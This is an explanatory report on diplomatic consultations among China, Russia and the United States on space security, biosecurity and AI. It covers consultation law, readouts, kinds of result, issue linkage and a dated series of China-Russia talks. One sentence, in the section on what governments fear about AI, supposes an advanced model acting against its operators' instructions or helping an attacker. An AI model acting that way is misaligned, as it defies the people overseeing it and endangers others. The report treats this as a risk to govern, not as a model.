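# Great-power consultations on outer space, biosecurity and artificial intelligence as a means of reducing risk

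## What these consultations are and what they can produce

The major powers hold government-to-government talks on outer space, biosecurity and artificial intelligence (AI). Space security concerns the safety of satellites and the placing of weapons in orbit. Biosecurity concerns the theft, misuse or escape of dangerous organisms and toxins. The talks on AI deal with its military uses and the dangers of the most advanced systems. Officials sometimes discuss all three subjects on one visit, as Chinese and Russian officials did in Beijing in February 2024. The United States and China use separate channels for the three subjects.

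Three pairs of governments matter most: China and Russia, the United States and China, and the United States and Russia. China and Russia are partners, and they use their talks largely to coordinate what both will argue elsewhere. The United States is a rival of both, and talks between rivals are meant to keep an accident or a misreading from turning into a conflict. The US-China talks on AI, which the two governments established in September 2026, are of this second kind. Diplomats call both kinds of talks "consultations", so nobody can tell from the word alone whether a meeting might reduce risk.

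### Consultation, negotiation and arms control

A consultation is a meeting where governments exchange views and information without having to reach an agreement, whereas a negotiation aims at one. The two overlap. Merrills, in the international law textbook *International Dispute Settlement*, treats consultation as a form of negotiation that governments use before a dispute exists, when one of them expects its plans to harm another. Consulting early helps because a government can change a plan more easily before carrying it out, and the same change made later may look like surrender to foreign pressure. Merrills cites US and Canadian antitrust officials, who have often adjusted their cases after hearing from the other side, for instance by asking witnesses only for voluntary testimony.

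Consultation gives the other state more than notification, which is only a warning, but less than a right of prior consent, which amounts to a veto. The Lake Lanoux arbitration of 1957 depended on this distinction. Spain argued that France needed its consent for a hydroelectric scheme in the Pyrenees. The tribunal rejected the argument but held that France had to consult Spain. It also held that a state could breach such a duty by breaking off discussions without justification or by systematically refusing to consider the other side's interests. Most bilateral talks on space, biology and AI rest on political will rather than a legal duty to consult, so a government that cancels the next round usually breaks no rule. Merrills finds that states prefer to keep consultation voluntary, and that it has proved hard to institutionalise except where both sides gain from reciprocity.

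Risk reduction means steps that make accidental or unintended conflict less likely without necessarily limiting weapons. For example, two states can warn each other before test launches without giving up any missiles. Such a warning is also a confidence-building measure, an agreed practice that shows the other side what an action means. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a state is doing what it promised. An example is a treaty that caps the number of missiles and lets inspectors count them.

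Governments do not agree on these terms. In *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Opatowski (2026) reviewed more than 100 official documents from the past decade and found no common understanding of what nuclear risk reduction includes. Some states count arms control treaties as part of it, while others mean only a narrow set of tools. Egypt, Iran and South Africa are among those that have expressed concern that it could become a substitute for disarmament. Several states also argue that risk reduction would be much less useful without arms control agreements alongside it, which is a concern now that New START, the US-Russian treaty limiting nuclear forces, has expired.

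The narrower aim is still appealing because it does not oblige states to give up any weapons. Ifri (2021), a French research institute, describes it as lowering the likelihood of nuclear use through better communication, predictability and restraint. The Dutch institute Clingendael (2020) points out that officials can discuss it without first settling polarised questions such as whether nuclear weapons have any value. In UK Parliament's *Space* (2026), a written answer from October 2026, the British government showed the same preference in space policy. It gave priority to non-binding measures against miscalculation and kept binding ones for cases where, for example, "robust verification is feasible".

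### The security dilemma

Much of the case for consultations rests on the security dilemma, a term the scholar John Herz coined in 1950. One state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight.

Suppose a government loses a satellite to a jammed solar panel and builds a repair craft that can approach a satellite, grip it with a robotic arm and move it. A rival's officers tracking the craft from the ground can see its manoeuvres but not its purpose. They realise that it could also grip and move the satellites that warn them of a missile attack, so they build an interceptor to be safe. The first government sees the interceptor as a weapon that could destroy its satellites, and its officers ask for something to counter it.

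The security dilemma is worst when defensive equipment is hard to tell from offensive equipment and attacking is easier than defending. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, tends to meet the first condition and is common in space, biology and AI.

A consultation could interrupt this sequence at several points. The first government could explain the repair craft before launch, announce its manoeuvres, or promise to keep a set distance from the rival's satellites. But a state planning an attack would offer the same explanations, so the rival needs information that it can compare with what its own sensors show. Explanation will not help if one side does intend to attack, because there is then no misunderstanding to correct.

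### What governments fear, and what the law covers

In space, governments fear attacks on the satellites they depend on for communication, navigation and warning, and collisions that scatter debris across useful orbits. The main law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IV, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The ban does not cover ballistic missiles that only pass through space, as the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains. It also does not mention conventional weapons in orbit, although some analysts read the treaty's emphasis on peaceful purposes as a broader prohibition. Article IX, in the text published by the American Branch of the International Law Association (2023), requires a state to consult before an activity that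 could cause "potentially harmful interference" with the peaceful activities of others, and allows a state that fears such interference to request consultation. The treaty has no compliance measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty*.

In biology, the fear is that a state or terrorist group will release a disease agent on purpose, or that one will escape from a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), members undertake to consult one another over problems (Article V) and may ask the UN Security Council to investigate an alleged breach (Article VI). Russia invoked Article V in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine, and UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*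 (2022) records firm denials from the United States and Ukraine. The convention has no inspectorate to settle such a dispute, so members have relied on their own resources to judge one another's compliance. UNIDIR (2023) describes verification as the convention's "elusive" layer, and members are still negotiating over it. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), their working group, whose seven subjects include compliance and verification, had five negotiating days left after August 2026 to finish a report for a review conference in 2027.

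The fears about AI are that it will fail or be misused. A military system might mistake a civilian aircraft for a missile, or an advanced model might act against its operators' instructions or help an attacker do harm. The general law of armed conflict applies, but no treaty deals specifically with military AI. The closest equivalent is a long-running discussion of autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A US-sponsored political declaration on responsible military use of AI is not a treaty, and although 46 countries had endorsed it by early 2024, China and Russia had not.

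### Who meets, and how the public learns of it

Diplomats sort meetings into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 meetings are official, with serving diplomats, ministers or heads of state speaking for their governments. Track 2 meetings bring together private experts with no direct government involvement, and Track 1.5 meetings mix experts with officials. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that runs such meetings, cites the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example of Track 1.5. That dialogue met from 2004 to 2019 and included serving officials and military officers. NTI's own US-Russia dialogue on cyber threats to nuclear weapons was Track 2.

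The unofficial tracks matter most when governments have stopped speaking to each other. Participants can try out an idea that an official could not voice and pass it on if it holds up in discussion, but they cannot commit anyone to it. According to the US Institute of Peace (USIP), neither kind of meeting carries the weight of official diplomacy.

After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, and these are often the only public record. Readouts of the same meeting can differ considerably, as Russia's and China's did after their talks in February 2024, even though the two governments are friendly and had little reason to contradict each other. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024) is entirely about military AI. The ministry wrote that the two sides had exchanged assessments,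 discussed each other's doctrines and paid particular attention to coordinating their work in the UN-backed group on autonomous weapons. It named no officials. The Chinese statement listed "outer space security, biosecurity and artificial intelligence" as the subjects and did not mention military use, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*.

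The gap between two governments' accounts of a meeting can be wider when they are rivals. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the accounts differed so much that an analyst on Brookings' podcast *The Beijing Brief* (2026) asked, "Were these guys even in the same conversation?" Semafor's *US, China readouts tell two opposing stories* noted that the White House summary covered Chinese investment in the United States, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, none of which appeared in the Chinese summary. The Chinese summary included a warning over Taiwan that the American one left out. Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) found no mention of tariffs in the American statements, while China said it hoped the United States would keep a promise to limit them.

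Governments can agree on wording and still mean different things by it. China and the United States both announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, argues that in American usage the phrase often implies risk reduction between rivals, while Chinese officials also use it to mean that the United States should respect China's "core interests", above all Taiwan.

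Governments write these readouts for several audiences. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken’s meetings in Beijing* (2023) identifies three for the Chinese summaries of a US secretary of state's visit: citizens who want to see their interests defended, officials who need to know that contact with Americans is acceptable again, and foreign governments. A readout is therefore good evidence that a meeting took place and of what the government that wrote it wants people to believe about the meeting, but poor evidence of what anyone conceded. A specific claim deserves more trust if both sides publish it, and a subject that neither side mentions may still have come up. Stock phrases carry almost no information. When the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold a New Round of Consultation on Strategic Stability* (2026) reports an "in-depth exchange of views" and "broad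 common understandings", an outsider cannot tell whether the two delegations solved a problem or read prepared statements to each other.

### Five kinds of result

Nearly every readout describes a useful meeting, so consultations are better judged by their results. These fall into five kinds, listed below from the easiest to announce and abandon to the hardest.

1. A meeting held. Officials met and talked. This has some worth between governments that had stopped speaking, since they at least learn whom to call, but it binds nobody to meet again.

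2. A shared position. The two sides take the same line on a question, often one that a larger forum will decide. In the space part of the February 2024 talks, China and Russia called for early negotiations based on their own draft treaty against weapons in space, according to Interfax's *Moscow, Beijing discuss space, biological security*. Partners reach such positions easily, and the target may be a third country. In the biosecurity part, TASS reported, the two paid particular attention to the military-biological activities of the United States, which was not in the room.

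3. Information exchanged. One government tells the other something that it did not know and can use, such as the purpose of a satellite or the details of an outbreak. An exchange of "assessments" may or may not qualify, and outsiders can seldom find out.

4. A standing channel or procedure. The governments agree in advance how they will contact each other or what notice they will give, and the arrangement continues after the delegations go home. One form is the incident channel, a standing line for quick warning of an accident or other dangerous event. Britain and Argentina, which had fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, set up a fuller system in 1990, with a direct communication link and at least 25 days' written notice of larger military movements in the south-western Atlantic. Merrills draws attention to how exactly the two governments specified the areas and units, which left less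 room for misunderstanding.

5. A checkable commitment. A government accepts a limit or a duty, and the other side has some means of finding out whether it complies. The means may be on-site inspections, inspections at short notice after a suspicion, or verification by a third party, all of which appear among the proposals that Opatowski collected. Nuclear arms control supplies the model, with eight legally binding US-Russian or US-Soviet agreements in about fifty years.

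Liu argues that the trade and investment boards produced by the May 2026 summit are valuable because they give both sides a standing forum to return to, whereas a government can delay or quietly revise a promised purchase. Liu adds that the boards manage the rivalry without settling it, and the same is true of a hotline.

The list ranks results by how firm they are, not by how much danger they remove. A working incident channel might prevent a war, while a fully verified limit on a weapon that nobody wanted would change very little. An announcement alone does not put a result on the list. If two governments announce a hotline and one of them leaves it unanswered, the hotline does not count.

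## Why states put space, biology and AI on one agenda

China and Russia discussed space, biosecurity and AI in a single round of talks in Beijing in early 2024. According to Interfax, officials discussed biosecurity on 31 January and space on 1 February. Governments could also address each subject separately when seeking a hotline, advance notice or a limit on weapons.

There are four plausible reasons for the grouping. The three technologies may raise the same problems, or AI may link the other two technically. The subjects may share an agenda because one department in each foreign ministry handles all of them. Or negotiators may want to discuss several subjects so that they can accept a loss on one in return for a gain on another. The evidence is strongest for the departmental explanation. The bargaining explanation has the most developed theory, but neither government mentioned a trade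 between subjects in its account of the 2024 talks.

### Shared features, and where the likeness fails

All three technologies are dual-use. *Chapter 5. Outer Space*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, argues that new technology, heavier traffic and the arrival of private companies mean that almost any spacecraft could have a military use. In biology, a laboratory that studies how a disease spreads in order to make a vaccine also learns things that would be useful in a weapons programme. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or attack it.

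Private companies do much of the work in all three fields, so officials often discuss activities they do not run. This has already caused friction over space. Dmitry Polyanskiy spoke for Russia at an informal UN Security Council meeting on the risks of satellite internet systems in low orbit (*Statement by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*). In a 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's State Council Information Office objected to companies using their space activities to intervene in other countries' wars. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but no treaty makes them responsible for what their AI developers do.

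It is also hard to know whom to blame when something goes wrong. A satellite may stop transmitting because of a fault, a piece of debris or an attack. An outbreak may start in nature or in a laboratory. If an AI system causes damage, investigators may be unable to tell whether its operators intended it.

The three fields differ, however, in how easily governments can verify each other's claims. Ground radars and telescopes can follow a satellite from launch until it burns up, so each government can check at least part of what the others have told it. Nobody can watch laboratory work from outside in this way. The same rooms and equipment can serve vaccine research and weapons research, and because organisms reproduce, the amount an inspector finds on a given day means little. AI models are even harder to check. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves,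 are a computer file, which someone can copy without removing the original. Satellites can photograph the large data centres where companies train such models, but the images don't show what is running inside.

Dual use does not by itself rule out inspection. Many chemical plants could make either ordinary products or ingredients for weapons, yet China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to its State Council Information Office. That convention has a standing inspectorate, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. Some ground-based space installations are also open to inspectors. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state for arms control, told the US Senate that American officials had recently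 inspected China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica, for the first time since 2012. He counted the visit as space security work, although the right to inspect the station comes from the Antarctic Treaty.

Shared features are a reason to compare experience across the three fields, but not to write common rules for them. They also do not explain why governments would choose these three, because cyber operations have all the same features. *International governance of artificial intelligence, cyberspace and outer space*, a chapter by Boulanin, Pytlak and Raju for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists synthetic biology among the disruptive technologies but treats AI, cyberspace and outer space as the three priorities for international rules.

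### What AI does in the other two fields

AI has become a working tool in both biology and space, so officials discussing either field increasingly have to discuss AI as well.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses do not infect people, and doctors hope to use them against infections that resist antibiotics. A month later, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) examined the software that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The software often missed harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The researchers worked with suppliers on a patch that caught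 most of them, but not all. Such a patch protects people much better if suppliers everywhere adopt it, so the United States and China could discuss its adoption in a joint meeting on AI and biosecurity.

AI may also help verify that states are complying with treaties. In a speech to the UN in September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and DiNanno told senators in March 2026 that the State Department was trying to build one "in the very near term". Such a system might search trade records, scientific papers and disease reports for patterns worth asking about. Other governments would have to trust it, though, and a government that came under suspicion would want to know who had trained the model and on what data.

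Space-tracking networks collect enormous numbers of brief sightings. Software matches each sighting to a known object, calculates an orbit and compares it with the orbit analysts expected. Machine learning helps analysts pick out the few objects behaving oddly. The US Space Force, whose work includes this tracking, published a plan in March 2025 for using data and AI more widely.

Errors matter most in missile warning, where satellites detect the heat of a launch and officers may have only minutes to decide whether a signal is real. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up decisions but that people would still make them. Sorting signals faster would give those people more time to think, but it could also encourage them to defer to the software. Developers can train and test that software only on simulations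 and missile tests, because they have no data from a real nuclear attack.

These links connect AI to biology and AI to space, but almost nothing technical connects biology to space. The links are therefore a better argument for two meetings, one on each pair, than for one meeting on all three. The Chinese government also puts little emphasis on the link between AI and biology. In its white paper, it mentions AI in the section on chemical weapons but not in the section on biosecurity.

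### Departments and official categories

The agenda of the 2024 talks looks far less unusual given how China's Foreign Ministry is organised. The ministry's Department of Arms Control has a page called *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, and its other headings include chemical and biological weapons, outer space and missiles, and information security. The documents on the AI page extend beyond weapons and include plans for AI capacity-building and a position paper on AI ethics. The department's director general, Sun Xiaobo, is also Coordinator for AI Affairs. Records on the ministry's website show Sun speaking as coordinator in August 2026 and leading China's delegation to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October.

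Russia's Department for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control covers a similar range of subjects. Its deputy director, Konstantin Vorontsov, spoke on four subjects within about a month in late 2025. He spoke to the UN disarmament committee about biological weapons on 22 October (*Выступление заместителя руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, 2025), and about conventional weapons two days later (*Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). He also spoke to the committee about weapons in orbit, according to the Gulf Times' *Russian Foreign Ministry warns of growing threat of outer space*. On 20 November he led the Russian side in talks on military AI with a Chinese team under Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese department, according to TASS's *Russia, China hold consultations on military applications of AI*.

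The Russian arrangement is older than the current interest in AI. From 2014 to 2019, according to the PIR Center's *Belousov, Andrey I*, a single division of the department dealt with an arms race in space, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for autonomous weapons. When two departments organised like this arrange a visit, they can cover several subjects on one trip, and that convenience is enough to explain why they do.

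Chinese policy texts show a similar pattern, though less neatly. Mokry's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (2025) compares China's arms control white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025. The 1995 paper covered nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and cuts to conventional forces. The 2005 paper, *China's Endeavors for Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (State Council Information Office, 2005), also covered missiles and an arms race in space, and placed the space heading directly after the one for biological and chemical weapons.

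The idea of a separate group of new security fields came later. According to a UN Geneva summary (2021), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for better security governance in "new frontiers", with space as the main example. He then turned to emerging technologies and to verification for the Biological Weapons Convention. In February 2023 China published a list of twenty priorities for its Global Security Initiative, a set of principles that it wants other states to adopt. In Peking University's reproduction of the text, *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), information security is number 13, biosecurity 14, AI and other emerging technologies 15, and outer space 16. These entries are adjacent but separate, and the Biological Weapons Convention appears much earlier, under number 4.

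By November 2025 the government had given the new group its own chapter, on "emerging fields", which covers outer space, cyberspace and the military uses of AI. Biosecurity is in the preceding chapter, with nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons. Mokry regards the new chapter as the biggest change in thirty years and sees it as an attempt to shape rules in areas where few exist. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* identifies the same three emerging domains. If this category had set the agenda for the 2024 talks, Chinese and Russian officials would have discussed cyberspace and left out biosecurity. Their actual agenda more closely matches the department's own list of responsibilities.

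A foreign ministry can put a subject on the agenda without controlling it. The white paper says China's arrangements for carrying out the Biological Weapons Convention also involve the defence, science, public security and agriculture ministries, the National Health Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Diplomats who offered to open a laboratory would need several of these bodies to agree.

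### Trading across subjects

Issue linkage means negotiating separate subjects together so that a gain on one can offset a loss on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, explained why this can help both sides. Many agreements would produce a net gain but give nearly all of it to one party. The winner could in principle pay the loser to accept, but governments rarely pay each other cash for security concessions. A second agreement that favors the other party can replace the payment.

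Suppose government A has many satellites and wants advance notice when government B's craft will approach them. A gains 3 from the notices and B loses 1, because B gives up some secrecy. B suspects A's laboratories and wants to visit them. B gains 3 from the visits and A loses 1.

| Terms | Value to A | Value to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space notices alone | +3 | −1 | B refuses |
| Laboratory visits alone | −1 | +3 | A refuses |
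| Notices and visits | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Notices, visits and an AI term | +4 | −1 | B refuses |

Each proposal fails alone, but together they leave both governments better off by 2. A then asks for a third term, outside testing of B's AI models, which would benefit A by 2 but leave B worse off by 3. B would lose 1 overall, so it rejects the whole package, including the two proposals it would have accepted together.

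Sebenius (1983) showed in *Negotiation Arithmetic* that adding or removing an issue can either create room for an agreement or destroy it. In this example A should drop the AI term, because A would have to give up 3 to compensate B in full and the term is worth only 2 to A. If the term were worth 5, A could offer B a further concession worth 4, and both would finish with 3 rather than 2. Adding a subject can therefore help both sides if its gains exceed its losses and the side that gains has something to give in return.

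Real negotiators do not have these numbers. Each government has a reason to exaggerate how much a concession would harm it, and the gains and losses fall on different people within each country. In the example, A's satellite operators receive the notices, while its laboratories have to accept the visits and may have allies in the cabinet.

States can also use linkage as pressure, withholding something until the other side gives way on an unrelated matter. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, suggest that the United States could tie security assistance more directly to a country's cooperation on nonproliferation. That may work with a partner that depends on American aid, but it gives the United States no leverage over China or Russia.

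### Why Washington has mostly kept the subjects apart

The State Department planned a single new bureau to handle the security side of emerging technologies, including AI, the biological sciences and outer space, according to the Arms Control Association. In June 2019 Eliot Engel, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, held up the plan, arguing that the bureau would deal too narrowly with cybersecurity. The Biden administration later appointed an envoy whose responsibilities included AI and biotechnology.

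Since a reorganisation in July 2025, according to DiNanno, the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation has dealt with biological weapons, and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats has dealt with space, cyberspace and AI. Both report to DiNanno, so one senior official could lead a delegation on all three subjects. But DiNanno described the new bureau's purpose as mainly to counter adversaries' use of technology, and Computer Weekly gave a similar account of its formal launch in March 2026. The arms control bureau handles strategic stability talks.

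A stronger reason to keep the subjects separate is what the other side would ask for. In October 2025, TASS reported, Vorontsov accused Washington of blocking talks on a binding treaty against weapons in space. In 2021, Wang Yi complained that the United States alone was preventing negotiations on a legally binding verification agreement for biological weapons. A joint agenda would let Beijing or Moscow make either demand a condition for progress on AI. In terms of the worked example, American negotiators would expect losses from the extra subjects.

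Separate talks can also go ahead when others are stuck. The Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) records that in April 2024 Washington was still trying to start consultations with China on nuclear risks. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva the following month. Talks on AI may also be worthwhile for the United States without a concession on space. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that such talks give Washington a better idea of China's progress and weaknesses.

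However, the United States and China have not kept AI entirely separate from other issues. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchanges of September 2026 within consultations on trade and the economy. A week later, a Chinese spokesperson described the AI dialogue as integral to a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Washington has kept AI apart from space and biology, but both governments have discussed it alongside trade, so a tariff dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

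Discussing the three subjects separately prevents negotiators from making trades between them, such as space notices for laboratory visits. It may also leave unclear who is responsible for problems that involve more than one subject. AI that helps a customer get past DNA screening, for example, concerns both the American bureau for biological weapons and the one for AI. An AI verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention would also need both bureaus.

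Combining the subjects leaves officials less time for each. When the State Department merged its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus, the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* warned that there would be less time and fewer senior people for each issue. Joint talks are also easier to stop. Suppose each of three channels has a one-in-five chance of breaking down in a given year, independently of the others. If they are separate, the chance that at least one survives is above 99 per cent. If any breakdown ends all three, the chance that they survive is about 51 per cent. The real advantage of separation is smaller because breakdowns are not independent. A government angry about Taiwan, for example, can suspend every channel on the same day.

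## The China-Russia consultations

No public quarrel has interrupted the talks between China and Russia, so the talks show what consultations produce when both governments want to keep meeting. Since 2023 the two governments have published many shared positions on space, biology and AI, mostly for UN bodies, but almost nothing about how each will behave towards the other.

### The Beijing talks of 2024

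Russia reported three separate meetings over two days, whereas China published a single statement covering all of them. The Russian Foreign Ministry described the talks as "inter-agency", so officials from outside the foreign ministries presumably took part, but it did not identify their agencies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the participants ran satellites and laboratories or only worked on policy.

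Of the three subjects, only AI was new to the consultations. Moscow hosted the first biosecurity consultation on 20 June 2023, according to Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry reports first Russian-Chinese biosecurity consultations*. Malay Mail (2023) reported a round on space eight days later, and the Russian Embassy in China (2024) called the space talks of February 2024 "regular".

The Russian summaries from 2023 and 2024 match almost phrase for phrase. On biology, both mention American military-biological activities, a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, and coordination within the convention, the UN and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional body to which both countries belong. On space, Interfax's *Moscow, Beijing favor soonest possible talks on multilateral instrument* records that in 2023 the two sides called for negotiations on the joint draft treaty and supported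 a pledge not to be the first to place weapons in orbit, as they did again in 2024. Nothing in the summaries suggests that seven months of contact had changed anything, though the ministry may have reused an old text after a livelier discussion.

The Russian ministry wrote that the meeting had confirmed how close the two countries' approaches to AI were. They differed on at least one large question, a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which China has repeatedly supported and Russia has not, as the South China Morning Post pointed out. When a UN committee voted on the first resolution about such weapons in November 2023, Russia opposed it and China abstained. The UN-backed expert group on these weapons was due to meet in March 2024, a month after the Beijing talks, which gave the officials a reason to discuss their disagreement, but neither government mentioned it.

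China's statement, as the newspaper quoted it, mentioned neither the American biological activities nor the military use of AI. China may have wanted to keep weapons out of its AI diplomacy, which it had built around its Global AI Governance Initiative since October 2023. It may equally have preferred a short list of subjects.

Russia also discusses these subjects with other countries. On 7 February 2024, six days after the Beijing talks, Russian and Pakistani officials discussed biological, space and information security and the military use of AI at the fourteenth round of their general consultations on strategic stability, according to the Pakistani Foreign Ministry (2024). Russia also holds biosecurity talks with Kazakhstan. In May 2026 the two sides paid particular attention to promoting a proposal by Kazakhstan's president for a new international body, according to the Government of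 Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and Russia Hold Interagency Consultations on Biological Security* (2026). Russian diplomats, then, use such meetings partly as a routine way to gather support.

### The rounds that followed

The next space meeting, in Moscow on 8 August 2024, fell under a different branch of diplomacy. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Hold the First Consultation on the Peaceful Uses* (2024) names Ma Xinmin, head of the ministry's treaty and law department, as the Chinese representative. China reported only an exchange of views. According to Chen's *China and Russia hold talks on 'peaceful' use of outer space*, Russia said the two sides had discussed space law, the safety and long-term sustainability of space activities, and the agenda of the UN committee on peaceful uses. Russia announced closer coordination, bilaterally and in international forums, as the result,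 though the discussion of safety could have led to practical arrangements such as a contact for collision warnings.

Officials came closest to repeating the 2024 format in November 2025, when they held three meetings in three days in Moscow. They discussed space on 18 November, according to TASS's *Russia, China reaffirm importance of joint actions to prevent space arms race*. They discussed missile defence, rather than biosecurity, on 19 November and military AI on 20 November. Li Chijiang led the Chinese side at all three meetings. Russia sent Vorontsov to the talks on space and AI, and Andrey Malyugin, the foreign minister's special representative for strategic stability, to the talks on missile defence.

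The missile defence talks seem the closest to risk reduction. TASS's *Russian, Chinese diplomats discuss missile defense issues* reports that the delegations analysed "destabilizing factors" and discussed ways to minimise them. The Russian ministry did not name the factors, but six months later the two presidents named one that neither of them controls, the American missile shield Golden Dome.

No published account since February 2024 describes a single visit that covered space, biosecurity and AI. Biosecurity came up at a higher level in May 2025, when the two sides exchanged a document on it during the presidents' meeting in Moscow, according to a China Daily report carried by the Vietnamese Foreign Ministry. The document created a standing procedure if it obliges each government to warn the other of dangerous outbreaks, but it is only another shared position if it repeats the usual language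 about the convention.

In 2026 the talks moved further from the original three subjects. Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov co-chaired a round on strategic stability in Beijing on 3 February, two days before New START expired. The Chinese readout names Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin as the other co-chair, but TASS's *Beijing, Moscow agree to promote arms control* names a more senior official, Ma Zhaoxu. Ryabkov may have met both.

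China and Russia discussed AI again on 6 May in Geneva, during consultations on information security. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and Russia Held a New Round of Bilateral Consultation* (2026) lists AI's effect on cybersecurity among the subjects. Wang Lei and Artur Lyukmanov led the talks, as they had led the information security round of April 2023. The ministry's *China and Russia Held a New Round of Bilateral Consultation* (2023) did not present AI as a main theme of that earlier round. Neither government has said that the two negotiators can serve as a channel for communicating about incidents.

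The presidents met again in Beijing on 20 May 2026. *No change in course* (Bogusz and Rodkiewicz, 2026) counts 42 sectoral and business agreements and two major political documents, a joint statement and a joint declaration. The declaration, republished by TRANSCEND Media Service as *The Russian-Chinese Communiqué* (2026), concerns the shape of the international order. The joint statement deals more directly with technology and, according to the Asia Society, promises closer work on AI, including its military applications and global governance.

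At the latest meeting, on 26 November 2026, Russia's deputy defence minister, Vasily Osmakov, and Chinese military officials held a "strategic consultation" by video. Putin and Xi had talked a week earlier at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Kommersant reported that it was the first such consultation between the two defence ministries and that, according to the Chinese side, they had agreed to hold them regularly. Xinhua's *Chinese, Russian militaries hold strategic consultation via video link* (2026) mentions military relations and the international situation, but not AI, space or biology.

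Judged by the five kinds of result, the series looks like this:

| Date and place | Subject | Firmest result in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, Moscow | Biosecurity; space | Shared positions |
| 31 January–1 February 2024, Beijing | Biosecurity; space; AI | Shared positions, perhaps some information on military AI doctrine |
| 8 August 2024, Moscow | Peaceful uses of space | Shared position: a promise to coordinate |
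| 18–20 November 2025, Moscow | Space; missile defence; military AI | Shared position on space; meetings held on the rest |
| 3 February 2026, Beijing | Strategic stability | Shared position |
| 6 May 2026, Geneva | Information security, including AI | Meeting held |
| 20 May 2026, Beijing | Presidential statement and declaration | Shared positions; extension of a 2001 treaty |
| 26 November 2026, by video | Military relations | Meeting held; a promise of regular rounds |

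The entry on doctrine is the most generous in the table. China learned something useful only if Russian officials went beyond published policy, for example by explaining which decisions Russian forces would never leave to software.

### Coordination and risk reduction

One way to distinguish risk reduction from coordination between partners is to ask whether a result would still matter if no third country existed. Advance notice of a missile test would matter just as much, so it counts as risk reduction, while a joint complaint about American laboratories would no longer matter, so it counts as coordination.

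By this test, nearly everything in the table is coordination, and much of it reaches the UN. Russia and China had their May 2024 joint statement circulated as an official UN document (United Nations, *Letter dated 4 June 2024 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2024). In October 2025 they and fifteen other states issued a joint statement on the UN secretary-general's mechanism for investigating the possible use of chemical and biological weapons.

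Coordination can reduce risk later. In a joint statement published by the Chinese Foreign Ministry, China and Russia call for a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with effective verification. If other members agreed and the protocol entered into force, inspectors could visit Chinese and Russian laboratories as well as American ones. China and Russia could offer each other such visits without waiting for other members, but there is no public sign that they have.

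Consultations between China and Russia can make wider agreement easier or harder. If Chinese diplomats privately persuade Russia to accept a limit on autonomous weapons, they will have removed an obstacle to consensus. But if the two countries agree to back each other's objections, other states will find it harder to isolate either one.

### The 2009 launch notification agreement

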